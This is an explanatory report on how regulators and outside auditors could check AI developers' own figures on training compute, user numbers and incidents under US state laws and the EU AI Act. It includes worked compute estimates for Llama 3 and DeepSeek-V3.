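# Verifying what AI developers report about themselves: compute, deployment and incidents

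## What do AI developers report about themselves, and why check it?

Companies that build large AI models publish technical papers and system cards (documents that describe a model and the tests its maker ran on it), announce user numbers at product launches, and occasionally post accounts of hacks and malfunctions. Some of this reporting is now compulsory. California has required filings from the largest developers since January 2026, New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Even when the law requires a report, the company usually writes it, chooses the method behind the numbers and keeps the records needed to check them.

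Governments rely on this material because they have little other evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should put its law into practice, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out badly, but delay could expose people to serious harm, so the state should first gather better evidence. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies verify their claims.

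AI developers have begun to disclose information about themselves, but verification is much less developed. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send it. Nothing in the text gives that office the power to inspect a developer's records. Errors can therefore affect policy directly. A company that undercounts its computing work may conclude that the law does not apply to it, and a legislature may assume that few incidents occurred because few were reported.

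### Three kinds of figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American one is 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months, and longer in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed in real training. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest one. That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one, so only the European rules cover the model.

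Deployment figures cover how many people or businesses use a system, how often, and for what. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI holds the account logs behind such a number, so readers have to ask the company what "used" means or how it counts one person with two accounts.

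Developers also report incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Incident reports are harder to check than compute figures, because computing requires physical chips and electricity, while an incident leaves a record only if somebody notices it and writes it down.

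### The vocabulary of checking

Auditors check any report separately for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy means that what the company reports is correct, and completeness means that it has left out nothing it should have reported. Suppose a developer describes three break-ins correctly but leaves out a fourth. Its report is accurate but incomplete. Completeness is usually harder to test, because the checker has to look for something the report doesn't mention.

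Materiality is the size of error above which a misstatement could change a reader's decision, so it depends on the decision. If a developer used 1.02 × 10^26 operations and reports 0.98 × 10^26, the error is about 4 per cent, but it would put the model below the threshold in three state laws. A developer that used 5 × 10^26 and reports 4 × 10^26 understates its compute by 20 per cent with no change in its legal duties. California's law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't set a percentage for what counts as material. A sensible tolerance for compute figures would have to shrink as the figure approaches a threshold.

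Assurance is an independent checker's stated confidence in a report, and it has different levels. For limited assurance, the checker mostly asks questions and looks for oddities in the numbers, then concludes that it found nothing to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence, including tests of the underlying records. The checker then gives an opinion, though not a guarantee, that the report is correct in all material respects.

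*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It defines an audit as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to evaluate a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and to verify the developer's claims about safety and security. Under that definition, an audit would probably not cover a user count in a pitch to investors, because the count is not a safety claim. It would cover a compute figure only if a safety claim or standard depended on it.

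### Who must file what, and with whom

The three American laws use the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The European Union's safety duties apply above 10^25 operations, regardless of revenue.

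| Law | Compute threshold | Start | Incident reports go to | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours |
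| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | more than 10^25 for safety duties | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |

California's law came first, and the others copy most of it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It must publish that framework too and review it every year.

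Other documents go to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which the law limits to a short list of grave events, within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the incident report need only include the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's public records law does not cover these reports. From 2027, the public will get an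 anonymised annual summary.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer to settle. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The form for reporting incidents, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, has the same four items as California's. The amendment also changed the test for who counts as a large developer from compute to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. This makes verification easier, since outside accountants already check revenue at most companies of that size and nobody routinely checks compute. The 10^26 compute threshold still determines whether a company is a frontier developer in the first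 place.

Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, a slightly different trigger from California's "discovering". It also requires large developers to supply machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Of the three states, only Illinois will make large developers hire an outside auditor each year. From January 2027, a large developer will also need a current disclosure statement, which Davis Wright Tremaine describe as a statement of ownership, on file with the state's emergency agency.

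The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations also have safety duties, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide published by the research organisation METR for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) note that the European AI Office can waive these safety duties for a particular company. They also describe the Code of Practice, which sets out in detail one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Companies that have not signed must show by other means that they comply.

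The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It requires much more detail than the American forms do. A signatory must give a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns its monitoring found and the corrective measures it took or recommends. It must then file updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A checker could test such an account against server logs and staff testimony, whereas a short plain statement contains far fewer details to check.

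According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider that gives it inaccurate information. It has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with the company.

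### What none of the four laws asks for

None of the four laws imposes an ongoing duty to report how many people use a model, and none requires a developer to declare its total compute holdings, meaning all the chips it owns or rents.

The American laws do not require developers to report the compute figure that determines whether they are covered. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide who must file, but its list of contents for a transparency report does not include compute. The developer calculates the figure privately and files nothing if it is below the threshold, so the state has no figure to question. The Illinois law uses the same list. New York's law follows the same template, and the lawyers' comparisons mention no compute or user figure there either. Only the Illinois disclosure statement leaves room for more, because the state agency prescribes its form and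 might eventually ask for information beyond ownership.

California's legislators seem to have seen the difficulty. Their statute does not supply a better definition, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

European law goes further on compute. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 condition, or of learning that it will, and the technical documentation must state the computing resources used in training. The Act sets no schedule for reporting user numbers, but one of its annexes lists them among the factors the Commission may weigh when deciding whether to put a model in the stricter tier. The annex presumes that a model has wide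 reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A separate European statute, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms and search engines to publish user numbers, but it does not cover AI models as such. The AI Office could ask a provider for its user numbers or chip inventory under its general power to request information, but figures available only on request are much less useful than figures reported every quarter in the same format.

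Without a figure for the developer's total compute, a regulator who learns that one model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train cannot tell whether the developer's other chips sat idle, served customers or trained a larger model.

### Which way the figures would lean

A company near a compute threshold gains by reporting less compute. Under the American laws, it could stay below the threshold without giving anyone a false number, by privately adopting a favorable interpretation of what counts as training. This incentive applies mostly to companies close to the threshold, because the state duties do not increase with compute above 10^26. A developer that used five times that amount gains nothing by reporting only four times. With investors and potential recruits, a company may instead want to overstate its compute, because a large training run impresses them.

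Companies usually have an incentive to overstate their user numbers, because they want to show growth when they raise money, sell advertising or court business customers. That incentive would change if a law imposed duties on companies with many users, as the European annex on stricter treatment partly does. The same company might then prefer to define "user" broadly when reporting to investors and narrowly when reporting to EU regulators.

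Almost any developer gains by reporting fewer incidents. Each report can lead to bad press, lawsuits and questions from officials, and a company that searches hard for incidents will look worse than one that does not search. A developer may earn credit by publicising an attack that it caught and stopped, as Anthropic arguably did in 2025, but this motive applies mainly to incidents that make the company look good.

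A developer's reports can give a false picture even if nobody lies. *Audit Cards* (2025) cites research from other industries on companies that game their audits, and warns that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead if a company reports them selectively or obscurely. Reports can also be poor because of neglect. A 2026 study listed by the Munich research centre MCML compared what developers and outside evaluators report about the effects of AI on society. It found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial, and its interviews suggested that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a rule. Its subjects included costs and infrastructure, which only the developer can report on with authority. These findings suggest where to check first, but they don't show that any particular developer has misstated its compute, users or incidents.

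Legal risk gives developers a reason not to shade their reports. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that others may now compare every transparency report and incident disclosure with what the company tells investors and customers. Discrepancies can lead to litigation and regulatory trouble. A developer that boasts of an enormous training run but treats itself as below 10^26 operations creates evidence that could be used against it. This pressure is weakest for incidents, because California and Illinois both keep incident reports out of public view, so an investor cannot easily compare them with the company's public statements.

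### A claim nobody can check is not yet a false one

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gave a first measurement of how many of developers' published claims an outsider could confirm. The study took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and checked whether a reader could validate each one from the information released with it. It scored each claim's reproducibility using a six-field rubric built for the purpose. Only 21 per cent of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

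Most of the failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, or no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. The same problems arise in the figures that concern a regulator. The term "active users" is ambiguous, a compute total without a counting rule leaves out the procedure, and an incident count means little to a reader who cannot see the logs behind it.

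Chaudhury fairly calls the audit a proof of concept. It covers 61 claims from twelve developers, or about five each. Even if the claims had been a random sample of everything such companies publish, the true share could still lie between roughly 13 and 33 per cent. The study used its own rubric, and more or fewer claims might pass under a different one. The claims also concern the performance, safety and reliability of models, so how far the result applies to compute or user numbers is a matter of judgement.

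A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, reached a similar result. It graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports of HELM, a public set of benchmark tests. On a three-point scale, it rated 38.1 per cent of the claims well supported and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. The difference between this 38 per cent and the 21 per cent reported above does not show that the studies disagree, since the samples differ and "well supported" is probably an easier test to pass than "directly verifiable".

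Chaudhury tested whether a reader could check developers' claims, not whether the claims were true, so these results don't show that four-fifths of what developers publish is untrue. Meta's compute figure, for example, would be just as true if Meta had published nothing else about the model. A false claim can also be checkable, and checking it is how people find out that it is false.

The two faults also need different remedies. A false figure needs a correction and perhaps a penalty, while one that nobody can check needs a tighter definition, better records or access for an outsider, and the company may have done nothing wrong. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements does little about vague ones, particularly as it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

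*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which deals with disclosures about training data, argues that lawmakers should not require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create the processes to support them. It argues that lawmakers should build the means of verification because existing privacy and consumer agencies lack the expertise and probably cannot investigate complaints about misleading disclosures.

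A filed figure can still be useful when an agency cannot check it at the time, because it commits the company to a claim that an employee or investigator may be able to test later. California's statute allows for some of this later checking. It protects employees in risk-related jobs who report violations, and it requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. But this helps only where a document exists, and a company that has privately concluded that it falls below 10^26 operations never has to write one.

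## What counts as training compute, and how can a true figure mislead?

Developers build a large model in stages. The first, pre-training, has usually taken most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection as the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers also run trial versions that they later discard, train smaller models to do the grading, and use existing models to write training material.

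Suppose a company uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on pre-training, 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, 0.15 × 10^26 on having a model write practice material, and 0.6 × 10^26 on runs that it abandons. Its training compute is 0.8 × 10^26 if it counts only pre-training, 1.1 × 10^26 if it adds reinforcement learning, 1.25 × 10^26 if it also adds the practice material, and 1.85 × 10^26 if it counts everything. Only the first figure is below the American threshold. The term "training compute" is loose enough to cover all four figures, and each is a correct sum, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would pass any of them.

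### Three rules for one total

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, the total covers "integer or floating-point operations" in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis likewise describes the total as pre-training plus what follows. This definition rules out the figure of 0.8, but the statute says the total "shall include" these stages, which leaves open whether it includes anything else.

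The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets this as all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what counts and what doesn't. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

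The third rule comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The study proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are made for this model and depend on the model's current state. The second condition is meant to separate work that only this model can use from work that any project could reuse.

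| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data (material a model writes for training) | Yes, unless the data are public | No, if other projects could reuse the data | Silent |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No | No | Silent |
| Training helper models | No | Only if they learn together with the main model | Silent |
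| Abandoned runs | No | No | Silent |
| Merged models | Yes, all the weights combined | Shared base once, plus separate training; for some designs, only the largest model | Silent |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same as any other | Same as any other, with one exception | Integer and floating-point both count |

### Where the rules differ

The rules all count reinforcement learning as training, but it involves both producing attempts and learning from them, and producing them can take far more compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play the board game Go against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute. The JRC test includes the search, because the positions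 the program learned from depended on how well it played at that moment. The most natural reading of SB 53 includes it too, though a company that wanted a smaller figure could argue that only the learning is training.

Another gap appears when two companies train the same model. Suppose one pre-trains it with 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and an unrelated company then adds 0.3 × 10^26. The model is over California's threshold, but the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so arguably neither company qualifies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company would take on a provider's duties because its modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3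 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The two European texts contradict each other on synthetic data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate any synthetic data that the public cannot obtain, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out whenever other projects could reuse the data. They argue that such data resemble an ordinary dataset, that nobody can easily tell which model wrote a given text, and that a company making its own data shouldn't look worse than one that buys them. They also point out that the same example may take ten times as much compute to produce if the developer keeps one answer in a hundred instead of one in ten.

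The Commission has the better legal case, since the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as the JRC study acknowledges. Its rule is harder to apply, though, because the developer needs a record of everything it generated and threw away, and a company that bought its data may not know how much compute was used to make it. The exemption for public data also allows a developer to lower its total by publishing the dataset, although this would give the data to its competitors.

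In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Both European texts exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher during distillation if it supplies its internal probabilities for each possible answer. If the teacher only generates text, they would treat that text as reusable synthetic data and exclude the compute used to generate it.

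A student can therefore have a modest compute figure while owing much of its ability to a teacher several times over the threshold. Under SB 53, the company that trained such a teacher is a frontier developer, but a student below 10^26 operations is probably not a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report. Europe may be stricter in practice. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries. It isn't clear how this fits with leaving out the teacher's compute.

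**Helper models.** The most common helper model is a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, but they count the compute used to train both models when each learns from the other, as in image generators that train one network to make fake images and another to detect them.

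Their test takes some judgement to apply. Their example is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. The compute used to produce the answers and grades doesn't count, because other projects could use them. Developers must still count the compute used to calculate the probabilities that the starting version of Tülu assigned to those answers, since these are useless to anyone else. Two careful engineers might well classify a newer technique differently.

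**Abandoned runs.** Both European texts exclude failed experiments. The European Commission reasons that such work improves the model only through the lessons people learn from it. The exclusion is sensible for a measure of what one model can do, and it removes 0.6 × 10^26 from the invented company's total, twice the compute the company used for reinforcement learning. A run is abandoned only if no later run uses its parameters. If engineers stop a run halfway and start the next one from the saved parameters, the earlier work has contributed directly to the final model, and the Commission's rule on reused weights would count its compute.

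The largest disagreement concerns models assembled from other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 operations each, then combines them into a mixture of experts (a design in which specialised parts of a network share the work). They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25. The European Commission's annex includes the compute behind any pre-existing weights that go into a model, which gives 10^26. The choice of rule changes the total tenfold, whereas adding synthetic data raises the invented company's total by 14 per cent. The JRC study acknowledges that its approach could allow a company to hide compute, but reports no evidence that anyone was doing so.

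**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. Erben and colleagues do the same, because models trained with the same number of operations are almost equally capable at different precisions. They make an exception for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers, and suggest that its count could be divided by about 38. But they base that factor on the energy each operation uses, not on the number of operations, and it would bring a run of 3 × 10^27 operations under the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 mentions integer operations, but the European threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a company that trained mostly in integer arithmetic could argue that it had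 performed few of them.

### Tolerances near a threshold

The invented company's figure is 1.1 × 10^26 under the JRC test or the stages that SB 53 lists, and 1.25 × 10^26 under the Commission's rule. Both exceed the American threshold. If pre-training had taken 0.65 × 10^26 instead of 0.8 × 10^26, the totals would be 0.95 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26, and whether the law applied would depend on how synthetic data was counted. No rule produces 1.85 × 10^26, although of the four figures it is the closest to the computation that the company's chips actually performed and that the company paid for.

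Both European texts also allow for imprecision. Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave small techniques out of its detailed records if together they used less than 20 per cent of total training compute. The 20 per cent figure is rounded up from the typical gap that remains after averaging two standard estimates of the same run. The developer would certify that the omitted techniques were below the limit, but the regulator could still order it to count a particular one.

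The study isn't entirely clear about whether the omitted work also drops out of the total. If it does, a company with 0.9 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning could report 0.9 × 10^26, because the second stage is only 18 per cent of the whole. The study argues that errors of this size hardly matter because compute thresholds go up in factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but a company just above a threshold has a reason to use the allowance to report a total below it.

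The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore estimate 0.8 × 10^25 operations in good faith when it has actually used 1.04 × 10^25. In its guidelines, the Commission tells such a provider only to keep monitoring its compute use and document its assumptions.

### What the total leaves out

Even a carefully defined training figure excludes inference compute, which a model uses when it answers questions. Using more inference compute can make the same model much more capable. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early commercial example of a model that reasons at length before it answers. A system can also generate many answers and select the best. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a 1,000-token answer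 takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take a thousand times as many, without changing the training figure.

Erben and colleagues leave inference out of the threshold because it happens downstream of the developer. That fits a model that customers download and run themselves, but it fits less well when the developer runs the service and decides how long the model may reason. Such a developer could train a smaller model, stay below the threshold and recover some of the lost ability by using more compute for each answer.

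Small amounts of extra training can also have large effects. The JRC study cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that took about 2 per cent of its original training compute. In the Tülu case, preference training took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the starting model, and raised an average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. The JRC study notes that small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broader reasoning of larger ones. But it also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training and got disproportionately large improvements in reasoning.

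The study proposes letting the regulator require developers to count the compute used for such techniques, however small the amount. This would do little by itself, because adding 2 per cent to a total barely changes it. A regulator would learn more if developers reported that the extra training took place and gave test results from before and after.

### Definitions, components and restatement

A single fixed definition would make figures comparable and stop companies from choosing the most convenient one, but it could soon go out of date. Erben and colleagues say that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models became widespread. They also say that every definition rewards designs that technically comply while avoiding its purpose. Numerical thresholds can also go out of date quickly. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act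 to Practice* notes that the Commission raised its threshold for calling a model general-purpose from 10^22 to 10^23 operations between the preliminary and final versions of its guidelines, which appeared within three months of each other.

Officials can also be too slow to update a threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Frequent changes also cause problems, since a company may start training a model under one definition and be ready to release it under another.

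This objection is much stronger against a fixed list of what counts than against a fixed way of keeping records. The invented company could report 0.8, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.6 separately, and the regulator could then work out the total under any rule, including one adopted later. A new technique would get its own line. None of the three texts requires developers to report this breakdown regularly. Developers would probably have to file it in confidence, because the split between stages is commercially sensitive. The JRC study found that, among companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published much about it. One failed experiment may inform several later models, so it would make more sense to report abandoned runs for the company as a whole than to assign them to a model.

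Stating the method is easier. A company that must notify the European Commission has to give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations. A reader is much less likely to be misled by "1.1, excluding synthetic data" than by "1.1" alone. But the duty applies only to companies that have crossed the threshold or expect to, and outsiders can often only guess about the rest. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. Even well-informed readers can misjudge the higher threshold of 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, yet Meta's published figure for its largest Llama 3 model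 in 2024 was already within a factor of three.

When a rule changes, developers should restate their old figures, as companies restate past accounts after a change in accounting policy. Suppose California began to count synthetic data, and the invented company then reported 1.2 × 10^26 for its next model. Its training compute would have fallen, because the old model's figure under the new rule is 1.25 × 10^26, but it would seem to have grown if readers compared the new figure with the original 1.1 × 10^26. Developers can restate a figure with simple arithmetic if they have kept its components, but doing so from the total alone is close to impossible. The restated figures should be used only for comparison, because a company that was below the threshold under the rule in force when it trained its model has broken no law.

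## How can a compute figure be checked from ordinary records?

A regulator can estimate the compute used in a training run in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved, or multiply the number of operations the model needs for each token by the number of tokens. Developers already hold most of the necessary records because chip time is expensive and they track it closely, and the European AI Office can ask for them. The developer needs to explain any large gap between the two estimates. Agreement shows that the developer's figures are consistent, but they may still be false.

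### Two estimates of the same run

The hardware estimate uses records of the chips:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rated maximum for the number format in use. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

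In an example from the European Commission, a model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time, or about 1.33 × 10^9 seconds. The chip's peak rate is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the seconds by the peak rate and the utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same hours would give about 4 × 10^23.

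The parameter estimate uses the design of the model and the size of its training data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to determine how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how the parameter should change. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, the software skips the last two operations for those parameters, so their multiplier is four.

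Either input can be miscounted. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so a checker must count only the parameters that are active for one token. The token count must include repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which makes about 10 trillion tokens. A company that reported only the distinct tokens would understate its compute by a factor of 164.

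The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. This computation increases with the length of the text, but the amount left out is usually small. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent.

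The hardware estimate counts all the work the chips did, including work a developer might have left out of its own count. But it can't separate two jobs that shared the same chips, and it misses work done on another company's hardware. The parameter estimate can assign compute to individual stages of training, which matters when a law counts some activities and not others, but it requires details of the model's design and dataset that companies guard more closely than chip hours. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates but prefer the hardware estimate for regulation. They would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log from every chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour.

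### What size of misstatement gets through?

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates in 23 cases where developers had published enough to calculate both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gap of about 2.1 was only one standard deviation above the average. The sample contains only developers that chose to publish these details, so the results may not hold for a company with something to hide.

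If honest estimates often differ by a factor of 1.4, a developer that understates one by 30 per cent will not stand out. One that reports half the true amount might also pass. The study suggests treating a more than tenfold gap between estimates as evidence of non-compliance, which is far too lenient near a threshold. A company could file a parameter estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 and a hardware estimate of 8 × 10^25 and still pass. A threefold gap would be a better trigger for questions because it is more than two standard deviations above the average, although 23 cases are a small sample for setting any fixed number.

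The study would set the official figure at the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product. This reduces the typical error, but it can also move a model across a regulatory threshold. A developer with a hardware estimate of 1.3 × 10^25 and a parameter estimate of 0.7 × 10^25 would have an official figure of 0.95 × 10^25, just below the European threshold. A hardware estimate well above the parameter estimate could also mean that the developer left some training out of its count, so a regulator should ask about the gap before averaging the two.

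The Commission's 30 per cent error margin is a little narrower than the average gap between the methods. Because of that margin, reported figures between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP deserve the closest look. The Commission justifies the margin partly on the grounds that compute is hard to estimate before training ends. Once training has ended, the developer knows its chip hours, so a regulator could reasonably expect a tighter figure.

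### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to make both estimates. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

At six operations per parameter per token, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The run used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The implied utilisation is about 35 per cent, well within the usual range.

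A careless checker who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well over the European threshold. The hardware estimate can also come out too high. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high. A checker who used that speed and assumed 60 per cent utilisation would get 1.1 × 10^25 from the same chip hours, which is also over the threshold.

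In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later reported that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. That gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the whole run. Multiplying the chip hours by the peak speed and the reported utilisation of 38.94 per cent gives the same total.

This match is weaker evidence than it appears. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the peak speed. A hardware estimate that uses the developer's own utilisation figure therefore already includes the parameter estimate. Chip hours and processing speed make a better test. Zhao and colleagues report 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip hours. This is almost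 exactly the number in the first report, although DeepSeek wrote both documents.

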